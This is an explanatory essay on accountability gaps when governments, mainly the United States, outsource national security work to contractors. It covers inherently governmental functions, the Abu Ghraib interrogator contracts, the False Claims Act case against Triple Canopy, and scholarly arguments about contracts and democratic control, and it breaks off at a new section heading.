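# Accountability gaps when governments outsource national security work to contractors

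## What is outsourced, and who is supposed to answer for it

Governments outsource national security work when they pay private organisations to do tasks that soldiers, intelligence officers or civil servants would otherwise do. Contractors guard diplomats, interrogate prisoners, analyse intelligence, maintain weapons and feed troops. Since 2025 some have also supplied frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for classified American military networks. The government normally sets the aims of the work, but the people who do it work for contractors, and many of the laws that require officials to explain their actions apply only to public bodies and their staff. Scholars and officials disagree about how much this reduces public scrutiny and whether better contracts could restore it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

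### How much governments outsource, and why

US federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War, accounts for more than three-fifths of federal contracting. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts the department's unclassified contract obligations at $521 billion, up 9.3% from the year before, while Federal Budget IQ's *Federal Addressable Market Shifts*, which relies on Treasury data, gives $491.6 billion. Both figures include warships and office software as well as the services that raise the hardest questions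 of responsibility, so neither measures how much sensitive work private firms do.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that at least 190,000 contractor personnel were working in and around Iraq in early 2008, roughly one for every member of the US forces there. Most of them cooked, drove, built or repaired things. Far fewer were armed. Singer (2005), in *Outsourcing War*, estimated that there were about 6,000 armed non-Iraqi contractors in early 2005. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Private Security Contractors in Iraq* reports that the Congressional Research Service thought the United States had apparently never before relied so heavily on contractors for security in a hostile environment.

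Governments give several reasons for using contractors, including speed and skill. A firm can recruit translators or guards for a single deployment and let them go afterwards. Dan Guttman, a specialist in government contracting, wrote for the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative journalism organisation, that the Pentagon had paid contractors to learn information technology without training and keeping enough officials who understood it. He also pointed to the caps that successive administrations placed on the number of civil servants to keep government small. Contractors did not count towards these caps, so work moved to them whether or not it suited them. The Army lost track of how many it used, and in 2002 its best estimate for Congress was between 124,000 and 605,000 service contract workers.

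The argument that outsourcing saves money is weaker. A government saves money if it needs people briefly and would otherwise have to train and retain them for years. But Singer reported that private military contractors earned two to ten times a soldier's pay, and that their employers billed the government even more, often for skills the contractors had learned in the armed forces.

Lower political visibility is a motive for outsourcing that governments seldom state. Singer argued that without contractors in Iraq, the Bush administration would have had to send more troops, call up more reservists or persuade allies to contribute, all of which would have hurt it politically. Official casualty lists left out dead contractors. In Colombia, hiring firms let the administration get around congressional limits on the size and role of the US military presence. These effects suggest a motive but don't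 prove that officials chose contractors to hide anything. Even so, a decision to outsource for speed or skill can also remove a burden that voters would have noticed.

### Accountability and the chain of responsibility

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that may call the actor to account, such as a superior, legislature, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine or dismissal to public disgrace. These need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean openness or good conduct, and it lets an observer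 check whether accountability exists. Publishing documents does not meet the definition, although it may be a precondition for accountability. Orders and rules issued in advance do not meet it either, because nobody has yet had to explain anything.

For a public employee, these relationships form a chain in which each level delegates authority to the one below and must explain its actions to the one above. An analyst at an American intelligence agency answers to a supervisor, who can give orders and start disciplinary proceedings. The supervisor answers, through several layers, to the head of the agency. The president appoints the agency head, usually with the Senate's consent, and answers to voters. Congress also oversees the agency by granting money, summoning officials and holding hearings, and its members also face election. In a parliamentary system the chain is more direct, with civil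 servants answering to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to the voters.

Accountability is imperfect even when only public bodies are involved. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. Government agencies also keep secrets and lose files, so any fair comparison has to judge contractors against agencies as they actually operate.

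A contract changes the bottom of the chain, so that the analyst answers to a manager in a company and the company answers to a contracting officer, the official with legal power to bind the government to an agreement. If the work is bad, the agency can reject it, withhold payment, end the contract or choose another firm next time, but it cannot ordinarily discipline the analyst. It also may not simply supervise the firm's staff as if they were its own employees, because federal rules restrict such "personal services" contracts. The Center for Public Integrity article lists conflict-of-interest rules, pay caps and limits on political activity that bind officials but do not bind contractors in the same way, even where the two do the same job.

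Outsourcing does not change the formal chain of accountability above the contracting officer. The agency head still answers for the contract, and the president answers for the agency head. But the contractor adds a link to the chain, and there is an accountability gap when explanation, judgment or consequence fails at that link because a contractor does the work instead of a public body. If an agency would have kept the same secret about its own staff, the public may have good reason to complain, but the contract did not cause the loss of accountability.

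Four channels are supposed to make the people who do the work accountable to the public, and each provides a different part of that accountability.

Freedom-of-information law helps the public get an explanation by giving it access to records. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it covers a document in a company's files only if the document counts as an agency record. The journalist David Isenberg used a FOIA request to obtain the specifications of the State Department's worldwide contract for protective security, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Singer's claim that private military firms' contracts were not subject to FOIA requests was therefore too broad.

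Inspectors general audit and investigate programmes from inside agencies and report to the agency head and to Congress. They can question people, establish facts and pass judgment, but how far they can investigate a company depends on statute and on the contract. They generally cannot punish. Bovens notes the same limit for auditors and ombudsmen in general, who expose failures and leave it to parliaments and ministers to act.

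Political responsibility imposes consequences when a minister resigns, a legislature cuts a budget or voters remove a government. This works only if people learn what happened and connect it with someone they can remove. The courts are the fourth channel and in one respect the most complete, because a judge can compel an answer, apply a written standard and impose damages or prison. But courts deal only with conduct that may have broken the law, and only when someone entitled to bring a case does so.

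### The legal forms of outsourcing

How much control the government keeps over outsourced work depends partly on the kind of agreement. The usual kind is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard US rulebook for government purchasing. A contracting officer signs it, and the office that needs the work appoints a representative to monitor the firm from day to day. The FAR provides default clauses on audit, disputes and termination. The agency owns the goods it accepts, but the firm often keeps ownership of software and technical data and grants the agency a licence. The breadth of that licence tends to depend on who paid for the development. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the most comprehensive rewrite of the FAR in over 40 years, which agencies are already applying through formal deviations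 from the old text while rulemaking continues.

Under a subcontract, the prime contractor (the firm that deals directly with the government) hires a second firm, and the government is not a party to their agreement. The prime contractor supervises the subcontractor and answers to the agency for the result. The FAR requires the prime contractor to include certain clauses in the subcontract. Any rights the agency gets in the subcontractor's work come from those clauses and the prime contractor's own terms. A guard hired by a subcontractor therefore has at least two companies between himself and the nearest official.

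Most of the FAR does not apply to an other transaction agreement. Congress created this type of agreement to attract firms that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the Pentagon uses it for research and prototypes, including its 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies. An agreements officer signs it. The terms for supervision, audits, disputes and ownership of the results are largely negotiated, so a protection that a FAR contract includes by default may be included here only if someone asked for it.

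In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, the state owns the site and equipment, and a private organisation hires the staff and runs the place. Most of the people who work there are not government employees, though the facility can look like a government establishment. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is run this way, as are several Army ammunition plants. The agency signs a long operating contract and typically keeps its own officials on site to oversee the operator. The government generally owns what the facility makes, and the contract determines who owns records and inventions.

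### Work that only officials may do

American law reserves some government work for federal employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The main guidance on applying this definition is *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets purchasing policy. The office later corrected the letter to make clear that it covered defense as well as civilian agencies. The letter kept the statutory definition and added two tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains.

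Two tests determine which functions only officials may perform. The first is whether the work is by nature an exercise of sovereign power, as are arresting a person, passing sentence and representing the United States in an intergovernmental body. Such work is reserved for officials however little choice it involves. The second is whether the person performing the function can commit the government to one course of action among several. If so, the function belongs to officials, unless existing rules already set the range of acceptable choices and officials oversee the result. A contractor may develop options or carry out a decision, provided that an official can override the contractor.

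The tests are clear in extreme cases but much less clear in national security work. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice, which is roughly what most intelligence analysts do. Officials keep direction and control of intelligence operations, but a contractor may write the assessment the director relies on. Security work is also hard to classify. Under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy letter, guarding becomes inherently governmental where the responsible official sees significant potential for it to evolve into combat. Someone has to make that prediction before signing the contract, and the firm's guards keep their right to self-defence if the prediction is wrong.

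The difficulty is clearest when contractors draft documents for officials to sign. Suppose an agency hires a firm to help with FOIA requests. The firm's employee reads the records, judges which passages the law allows the agency to withhold, blacks them out and writes the reply. An official signs it. This appears to comply with the rules, which let a contractor prepare the reply but require an official to approve it. But the official has made the decision herself only if she looked at the records and had the time and knowledge to disagree. Under guidance from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a contractor oversteps if its draft is "so close to a final agency product" that it pre-empts the official's decision. The office prescribed having enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently. Such staff had become scarce at the Pentagon. According to an audit cited in the Center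 for Public Integrity article, the Pentagon cut its purchasing workforce from 460,516 to 230,556 during the 1990s, while the number of purchasing actions rose.

Enforcement is weak as well. Before a service contract goes ahead, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) requires a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The agency that wants the contract makes this determination, although White House budget officials may review it. The 2011 letter created no right that anyone could enforce in court. It also listed combat and certain kinds of security as work for officials, and its drafters expected the FAR to add them to its own list. As of March 2026, the regulation still did not list them, and neither does the replacement text in the *FAR Overhaul*. Both lists are only illustrative, so the omission does not permit an agency to hire a firm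 to fight, but it gives contracting officers less guidance in the cases that matter most.

An agency can have a clear rule and not apply it, as the Army did when it bought interrogators for Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, according to the Center for Public Integrity article. In December 2000 the Army determined that intelligence work of this kind was inherently governmental, partly because it had less control over contractors than over its own personnel. It ordered that the rule be included in the next edition of its field manual on battlefield contractors, but a contractor wrote the manual and the rule was not in it. The Army later obtained the interrogators from the firm CACI through an existing agreement for information technology services. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had made that agreement, and the Department of the Interior administered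 it for a fee. Guttman found no sign that any of the three agencies had checked whether the agreement covered interrogation, or whether the Army had already reserved the work for officials.

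## The case that contracting weakens democratic control

Several American legal scholars argue that outsourcing sensitive work takes control away from voters and legislators, sometimes even when the contractor does exactly what the agency asked. They see failures like the Army's purchase of interrogators as more than administrative lapses. Martha Minow of Harvard Law School, Jon Michaels of UCLA and Paul Verkuil of Cardozo School of Law have all made versions of this argument, and Minow and Michaels draw on Guttman's research into contracting.

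None of them wants to end outsourcing. Minow had earlier described the benefits of hiring private and religious organisations to run schools and social services, provided that public values governed the spending. In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), Verkuil accepts contracting for ordinary work but argues that the executive must do crucial tasks itself unless Congress has allowed it to delegate them. He argues this partly because he thinks holding public office changes people, and that the oath, the security clearance and the wish to achieve public goals set officials apart from private employees.

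That last claim is hard to test, but most of the case is easier to test. Volokh (2026), a law professor at Emory, observes that critics of privatization usually rely on facts, and think it matters whether a provider is public or private only because that affects something else, such as the treatment of prisoners. Critics of military outsourcing mostly argue this way too, and they describe several ways a contract could weaken control.

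### How outsourcing could weaken control

One way contracting weakens democratic control is by moving information to an organisation with no duty to disclose it. Minow (2005) notes in *Outsourcing Power* that a company can advertise its work in Iraq and still refuse questions from journalists or Congress by claiming the answers are commercially sensitive. The same argument can keep an agency's own records secret. In 2004 a federal appeals court blocked the release of prices that the Air Force paid McDonnell Douglas to service aircraft, and a dissenting judge objected that the public could no longer tell whether it was getting value for money. The government had also outsourced its online database of defense contracts, after which people had to pay to search it.

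The loss is only partial, as Isenberg's request to the State Department showed. Another example, from Minow, is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project that developed tools for searching personal data for signs of terrorism and awarded much of the work to private companies. A nonprofit sued under FOIA and obtained information about the contracts, including the names of the firms and universities involved. This information showed whom the agency had hired, but it was not a full account of what they did.

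Outsourcing also splits responsibility, so that each party can blame another. After the abuses at Abu Ghraib, CACI denied that its employees had taken part and added that the people in question no longer worked for it. A second firm, Titan, said that the man linked to it worked for a subcontractor. Subcontracting makes it easier to shift blame in this way. Marie deYoung, a former Army captain who had worked for Halliburton, the largest logistics contractor in Iraq, testified that the company's subcontractors hired subcontractors of their own. She said that these layers led to a loss of control over one project and a price four to nine times what it should have been. The GAO also found in 2000 that Army officers in the Balkans did not know whether they could control what contractors did.

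In *Beyond Accountability*, Michaels (2004) is concerned with the power that contractors give a president. Congress decides how large the armed forces are, pays for them, confirms their officers and authorises their use in war. Most of these powers apply to soldiers, so a president who sends contractors instead may not need congressional approval.

Michaels makes a constitutional argument from Singer's point that contractors spared the Bush administration unpopular choices about troops. Congress may keep the army small partly to discourage foreign interventions. A president who then asks for more soldiers gives opponents a chance to question whether the war is worth fighting, and hiring contractors avoids that debate. Michaels suggests that George W. Bush would "perhaps" have been less eager to invade Iraq without tens of thousands of contractors, though he has no direct evidence of what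 Bush would have done.

The effect on reporting is easier to document. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report to Congress when they send troops into hostilities, and other laws require reports on covert operations by the CIA. Michaels found much weaker reporting requirements for private firms. When an American company worked for a foreign government, the State Department had to notify Congress only if the contract exceeded $50 million. In 1994 the United States licensed one such company, Military Professional Resources, to train and advise the Croatian government. The political scientist Deborah Avant, whom Minow cites, argues that licences like this let the United States help an ally while denying that it is pursuing a foreign policy. Congress can also overlook contracts for the US government that run through the Interior or Commerce Department, because the committees that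 oversee those departments know little about military work.

Congress could close these gaps by extending its rules to contractors, and Michaels accepts that the loss of control may last only until it does. But legislators first have to notice the problem, and by then a president may have committed the country to war.

Contracting can also drain the expertise an agency needs to supervise contractors. The Pentagon's cuts to its purchasing staff in the 1990s fit what Verkuil's *Outsourcing Sovereignty* calls "an emptiness at the center" of government. *Outsourcing Is Not Our Only Problem* (Pierce 2008), a review of the book, notes that Verkuil also criticises the number of contracts awarded without competitive bids. The procurement scholar Steven Schooner told Congress that agencies without enough staff to manage many contracts have to sign larger and more complicated ones, which are harder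 to oversee. In Iraq, the Pentagon relied on one contractor to watch the rest, hiring Aegis for $293 million to coordinate more than 50 other security companies.

Experienced people also leave. A professor at the US Military Academy told Minow that an officer could retire on about half pay and return the next day as a consultant in essentially the same job, collecting a salary on top of the pension. The government then has the person's skills only under contract. If only a few firms can do the work, it also loses the threat of hiring someone else, which is supposed to discipline contractors. Minow, citing Guttman, notes that officials find it difficult to suspend a major contractor when a handful of companies dominate the field.

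Finally, a firm may advise on the policy that it profits from. Guttman was concerned that contractors had moved into planning, policy writing and budgeting, which most citizens assume officials do. A company that helps define a problem can define it as one that needs more of its services. Minow gives two examples. John Poindexter, who oversaw Total Information Awareness at the Pentagon, had previously worked with a company that developed the research tools behind it. DynCorp, Bechtel and Halliburton, all of which won contracts in Iraq, gave more than $2.2 million to political causes between 1999 and 2002. Neither example shows that a firm's interest changed a decision, and Minow says only that it is reasonable to wonder about the influence of contractors' lobbying on foreign policy.

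### The loss of a check inside the executive

Michaels later developed a stronger claim in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, one that does not depend on contractors being secretive or badly supervised. He starts with the growth of federal agencies in the 1930s. These agencies could write rules, enforce them and judge disputes, combining powers that the Constitution had divided between branches. He argues that Congress and the courts responded by creating new rivalries around the agencies. Political appointees lead an agency, but they have to work with civil servants they cannot easily fire and with members of the public who have legal opportunities to object.

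Because civil servants have job security, an official who thinks an order is unlawful can say so, put the objection in the file or report it to someone outside the agency with less fear of losing her career. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, give the example of the career civil servant whose disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. The disclosure led to impeachment proceedings.

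A firm has reason not to offend the officials who decide whether it gets more work. Michaels, in *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010), imagines a health secretary whose staff resist the president's family-planning policy. The secretary hires a think tank to do the research and draft new rules, and the think tank, which wants further contracts, supports the policy more readily. Nobody breaks the contract or hides anything from the secretary. But such contractors become, in Michaels's phrase, "too accountable" to the people who hired them, and Congress and the courts lose an independent source of information about what the agency's leaders are doing.

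Michaels calls such arrangements "workarounds", meaning contracts that let the executive do what it could not do, or could do only with difficulty, through its own staff. Another of his hypothetical cases, closer to national security, involves the Department of Homeland Security. Privacy laws restrict how the department may collect personal data but largely do not restrict private data brokers, so the department can pay brokers to gather the information and pass it on.

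The claim about civil servants depends on several premises. The most basic is that they have secure jobs and are willing to use that security to speak up. If a government makes its staff easy to dismiss, they have much the same reason to stay quiet as contractors do.

The argument also applies only to work that civil servants would otherwise do. This is true of many analysts and policy staff, but much less so of armed guards. The contractors the Bush administration hired to protect President Karzai of Afghanistan replaced Special Forces soldiers, who serve under military discipline and have far less freedom to object than civil servants. Minow cites a case that points the other way. A civilian officer in Bosnia reportedly said that military commanders had told him to lie about a scandal involving DynCorp. He was able to resign, which a soldier could not have done. The story is weak evidence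 because it comes from a letter to a newspaper, but it shows why the comparison depends on which public employee the contractor replaces.

The claim also assumes that firms give in more easily than officials. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which would have barred defense contractors from doing business with it. One refusal cannot show how firms usually behave, and the penalty gives other suppliers a reason to comply. But this one does show that a firm can resist, at least if it is willing to risk losing business. Goodwin and Salem find little reassurance in this, because the limit on the government's conduct came from a company's resolve rather than a legal requirement.

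The most contestable premise is that resistance by civil servants protects democratic control. It plainly can when an order is illegal, because the official is upholding a law that Congress passed. Michaels's health department is a harder case. Voters elected the president, the policy may be lawful, and the staff who obstruct it answer to voters only through the leaders they are resisting. Someone who voted for the policy could reasonably see the think tank as restoring democratic control. The premise is therefore much stronger for unlawful orders than for unpopular ones. *In Praise of Privatization*, a reply in Notice & Comment to Michaels's later book on the subject, accepts his account of the checks inside agencies but rejects his conclusion.

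### Accidental and deliberate gaps

These arguments describe both accidental and deliberate accountability gaps. Accidental gaps open when an agency outsources for ordinary reasons and then supervises badly. In other cases, officials choose a contractor to avoid scrutiny or a legal limit, a practice Michaels calls "tactical privatization".

An accidental gap would show up as unfilled monitoring posts, missing files and officials who lack the information themselves, and it would affect routine work as much as politically sensitive work. Much of Minow's evidence fits this pattern. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 24 contracts from 2003 and found that 13 lacked adequate surveillance. Similar complaints about Los Alamos, which the University of California ran, went back years before the Iraq war. But neglect is harder to excuse once someone has pointed it out, and the Pentagon missed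 the deadline when Congress told it to produce a plan for supervising private security companies.

The best evidence that officials created an accountability gap deliberately would be a memo or testimony showing that they considered a legal limit and hired a firm to get around it. Without that, suspicion is still reasonable if contractors cost more than public staff and bring no special skill, or if hiring jumps just after Congress caps troop numbers. Michaels's case studies offer this kind of indirect evidence. He writes that governments can use contractors to avoid Congress and "perhaps" already have, which fairly describes what he shows.

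Some evidence of secrecy in contracting does not show that governments hire contractors to avoid oversight. The Pentagon blocked efforts in Congress to get full information about Halliburton's bills under a $2.5 billion contract. The secrecy was deliberate, but it came from a public body after the contract began, and it does not show why the Pentagon hired Halliburton. Agencies can hide a contract from the usual committees by buying through another department, but they also buy this way because it is quick.

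Michaels argues that if contractors spare a president from asking Congress for troops, Congress loses influence whether or not the president intended it. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. Defenders of outsourcing recommend more auditors and better contracts, which could fix weak supervision. These measures would do much less about officials who want to avoid accountability, because the same officials write the contracts. Michaels therefore proposes reducing the legal differences between contractors and soldiers, so that officials can no longer avoid a rule by using one instead of the other.

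### What the critics' view predicts

If contracting makes government information harder to obtain, as critics argue, requests for records should fail more often when a contractor did the work than when an agency did similar work. The reason for these failures should be that the firm holds the records or claims commercial confidentiality. If classification explains nearly all the refusals, outsourcing has added little to existing secrecy.

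Auditors should find it easier to check a contractor's invoices than its staff's conduct, and hardest to follow work through layers of subcontractors. Audits should also work better where the agency has kept enough experts to understand what it bought. But if officials hired a contractor to get around democratic controls, it could do exactly what they wanted and pass every audit, because the fault would lie in the decision to hire it.

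If this view is right, contractors will face prosecution or discipline less often than soldiers and officials who did comparable things, and firms will keep winning work after serious failures. Minow's main example is Bosnia, where DynCorp dismissed employees implicated in sex trafficking and none of them faced prosecution. The US military later used DynCorp to train Iraqi police.

If contracting weakens democratic control, a government should lose less voter support over contractors' deaths and misconduct than over soldiers', and legislators should ask fewer questions about them. Michaels points to a bombing in Gaza in October 2003 that killed three American contractors guarding US diplomats. The attack was in the news for about a day and did not change policy. He suggests that the deaths of three soldiers might have drawn a stronger response, but one attack cannot establish that. Testing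 it would require comparing how people react to the same loss when the dead are soldiers and when they are contractors.

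## The case that contracts can bind firms as well as public employment does

Other scholars attribute many of the same failures to poorly written and poorly enforced contracts. An agency can require a firm to train its guards or open its files as a condition of payment, and it can impose penalties on the firm that it could never impose on its own offices. Some writers also argue that most of the trouble comes from secrecy and executive discretion, which protect public employees too.

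### Writing public duties into contracts

Jody Freeman, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006) that outsourcing could extend norms such as due process and equality to organisations that would otherwise be free to ignore them. Companies want government work, and the government can make them accept public goals in return. Freeman calls this "publicization".

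Freeman's best example is a model contract for private prisons in Texas, which she describes in *The Contracting State* (2001). It requires the operator to train its staff to the same standard as state employees and to gain accreditation from a professional body within eighteen months. The operator must also carry insurance of up to $2 million per incident against civil rights claims. State officials may enter the prison at any time, see its records and end the contract for any material failure. She points out that the state can use such a contract to demand standards that its own prisons may not meet.

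In *Public Law Values in a Privatized World* (2006), Laura Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, applies this approach to work abroad. She proposes contract terms that protect whistleblowers, let the public take part in negotiations and allow a contract's intended beneficiaries to enforce it. She says these terms are no panacea but may be at least as effective as the weak enforcement of international law.

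*Book Discussion “Outsourcing War and Peace”* (2012), a summary of the book, says that military and foreign aid contracts were worse than domestic ones for prisons and health care because they lacked precise terms on vetting staff and training them in human rights law. After Blackwater guards shot Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007, a State Department review found that the embassy's guidance was clearer about when guards could use deadly force than about how they should use it. The State and Defense Departments also had different rules for their contractors. They later agreed on common rules, which supports the book's argument that poor drafting caused some of the problems.

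*A Wolf By the Ears*, by Gambone and McGarry, defends the industry's record of reform in more detail. Contracts in Iraq listed the weapons and ammunition that guards could carry, and companies had to submit a target shot by each guard to prove that he had sighted his weapon properly. Government auditors checked every quarter that guards were qualified and knew the rules on using force. The State Department later hired federal employees to monitor firms' compliance. McGarry worked for the department's security service, and the article says much more about new rules than about whether guards behaved better under them.

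### Penalties that work on firms

A written performance standard gives an agency something to enforce. If the firm's work falls short, the agency can reject it or end the contract, and can often charge the firm the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also end a contract when the firm has done nothing wrong, which lawyers call termination for convenience. Freeman notes that courts read this power into federal purchasing contracts even when the agency forgot to include it.

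An agency can discipline its own staff or reorganise a failing unit, but it cannot usefully claim damages from that unit as it could from a contractor, because the Treasury would be paying itself.

Officials can also bar a firm from new federal contracts. Suspension is a temporary ban during an investigation or legal proceedings and requires only adequate evidence of wrongdoing. Debarment normally lasts up to three years and requires stronger proof, such as a conviction or evidence that the firm seriously and wilfully failed to perform. Either one usually applies across the executive branch, which could ruin a company that depends on government work. But both exist to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish past conduct, so a firm that replaces its managers and tightens its controls may avoid exclusion. An excluded firm's existing contracts can continue, and an agency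 head can make an exception for a compelling reason.

All these penalties depend on an official deciding to act, but the False Claims Act lets a private person start the case. Congress passed it in 1863 to deal with suppliers who were cheating the Union army. A company breaks this law if it knowingly asks the government for money on false grounds, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. It owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

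The whistleblower, who is often an employee, files a complaint in federal court under seal, so the company does not learn of it. She gives a copy and her evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to investigate, and judges often grant extensions. If the department takes over the case, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25% of any money recovered. If it declines, she can continue without it, and her share rises to 25 to 30%. The government keeps the rest. The False Claims Act also lets her sue an employer that punishes her for bringing the case.

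Triple Canopy faced such a case over its work at Al Asad, an air base in Iraq. Its 2009 contract required guards to pass a marksmanship test. Omar Badr, a company medic, alleged that its Ugandan guards could not shoot well enough and that supervisors had falsified their scores while the company billed for them as qualified. He sued in 2011, and the Justice Department joined the case. The trial judge dismissed the government's main claim because the invoices contained no false statement, but an appeals court revived it. In 2017 Triple Canopy settled for $2.6 million, with no finding that it was liable. At the usual rate for a case the government joins, Badr's share would have been between $390,000 and $650,000.

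In this case, contractual accountability worked much as its defenders describe. The contract set a standard, an insider reported that the company had ignored it, and the company paid. If an Army unit had faked its soldiers' scores, its commanders might have disciplined someone, but nobody could have sued the unit under this law. The Act also bars members of the armed forces from bringing such suits against one another over their military service.

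But the case took six years, and the money compensated the government, not anyone the guards had put at risk. The law also punishes deceit about the work rather than bad work. If the contract had not required a shooting test, or if the company had admitted that its guards were poor shots, Badr would probably have had no case.

In a comment on Dickinson's summary, Benjamin Davis objected that contract law generally allows a party to break a promise and pay compensation, without punitive damages, so a company may treat a violation as a business cost. Triple damages make that choice less attractive to a firm that lies about its work, but they do not deter one that openly performs badly.

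### What secrecy and scarce suppliers do to these tools

Freeman and Dickinson both say that contracts work only under certain conditions, starting with clear terms. Texas can count how many prisoners pass an exam, but it is much harder to specify good judgement in a guard or candour in an intelligence analyst, and a firm has reason to save money on whatever the contract does not measure. Even the rules on force in Iraq, which permitted self-defence, were open to interpretation. Gambone and McGarry report that guards who came under fire at a fixed site sometimes left it to hunt the attackers, often with the military's full support.

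Secrecy is a further problem because outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has broken terms they are not allowed to read. Freeman wants community groups and professional bodies to help watch contractors. Dickinson had similar hopes for an international code of conduct for security companies, with independent audits and a grievance procedure. Neither kind of monitoring can do much without access to the work. A whistleblower in a classified program has the evidence but may be unable to use it. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer dismissed by the defense company TRW, sued it under the False Claims Act over its missile defense work. A judge threw out the case in the early 2000s after the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets.

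Supervisors also need the training and time to enforce the terms. Freeman argues that agencies must shift their attention from fraud and waste to the quality of the work, and that they won't do so if Congress asks only about fraud. Dickinson cites 2012 testimony that the government had not properly vetted 90% of the roughly 24,000 private security contractors that the Pentagon and the US aid agency had hired in Afghanistan. Supervisors for classified work are even harder to find, because they need the right clearance as well as expertise.

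Finally, the agency must be able to hire another firm. Volokh argues in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012) that an agency can have more control over a firm than over employees with civil service protection, because it can decline to renew the firm's contract. That power is weak if no other firm can do the job. Gambone and McGarry report that when the State Department sought guards for its embassy in Kabul, only two companies submitted bids that met its legal requirements. The company it hired, ArmorGroup North America, had poorly trained staff and inadequate supplies. Classified work narrows the choice further, because a new supplier needs cleared staff and secure premises before it can start. An agency with only one supplier can still threaten to suspend it, but a suspension would also stop the agency's own work.

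The political scientist Allison Stanger doubts that better drafting addresses the underlying problem. In *The Clash of Market and Civic Values*, a 2012 reply to Dickinson on the law blog Opinio Juris, she argued that contracts are hard to enforce because private and public interests coincide less often than people assume.

### Public agencies keep secrets too

Volokh responds to arguments like Stanger's by saying that public employees have private interests too. A government can act only through people, and it pays nearly all of them, whether it calls the arrangement employment or a contract. Employees and contractors alike may be lazy, overzealous or inclined to cut corners. He accepts that the two groups may behave differently, but says that someone has to show that they do.

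He also points out that some legal protections favour the public employee. Guards at public prisons have qualified immunity, a defence that blocks many suits for damages, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend it to guards at private ones. Michaels values civil service rules because they let officials resist unlawful orders, but those rules can also make it harder to remove an official after serious misconduct.

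The abuse at Abu Ghraib is hard to blame mainly on contractors. In an article for the Cato Institute, Isenberg concludes that regular military forces committed most of it, though he warns that much of the relevant material was still classified. He found no sign that the Army used the contractors CACI and Titan to avoid oversight. The clearest attempt to evade scrutiny came from the CIA, which asked the Army to hold certain prisoners without recording them. One public agency was helping another hide prisoners, so a better contract with CACI would not have stopped it.

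A claim that contractors escape accountability needs a comparison with public employees. Suppose that 100 shootings by private guards lead to only two prosecutions. If 100 similar shootings by soldiers also lead to two, hiring the company has made no difference to the chance of prosecution. If the soldiers' shootings lead to ten, the use of contractors may explain the gap of eight.

An investigator can fairly compare how contractors and soldiers are held accountable for shootings only if the incidents and the records are similar. Guards escorting convoys through Baghdad will fire more often than soldiers at a quiet base, and in different circumstances. If soldiers report every shot and guards report only some, the investigator will be comparing nearly all of the soldiers' shootings with the most visible of the guards'. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because the government may withhold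 its own staff's records as well as the firm's. A lack of evidence that contractors are less accountable is therefore weak evidence that they are equally accountable.

Sharon Dolovich, a legal scholar whom Volokh cites, has criticised the comparative approach in her work on private prisons. A contractor can look acceptable merely because the agency is just as bad. A government can use a comparison to decide whether to change who does the work, but not to judge whether either one's standard is good enough.

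### Where the two sides differ

Critics and defenders of contracting disagree partly about how large the gaps are. Critics expect contractors to make it harder to get information and impose consequences than the agency's own secrecy already does. Defenders think the extra loss of accountability may be small, or that a well-supervised firm may even be easier to hold to account than a public office. Volokh's argument does not settle this, but it places the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference, including those who say that contractors do better.

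The two sides also disagree about whether contract terms can remove the gaps. They probably can where an agency forgot to ask for something, such as a shooting test or access to records. Contract terms are harder to rely on when an official does not want the information, because that official's agency writes the contract and decides whether to enforce it. Freeman sees it as an advantage that contracts can help agencies achieve indirectly what they cannot do directly for legal or political reasons. This is very close to what Michaels calls a workaround.

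A remedy for that case has to come from outside the agency. Volokh suggests that Congress could extend a law like FOIA to private providers, and an agency could not waive that law by leaving a clause out of a contract. The False Claims Act partly provides such a remedy by letting an employee sue without an official's permission. But the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss the suit over the whistleblower's objection, and courts usually agree.

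## Does freedom-of-information law reach contractors' records?

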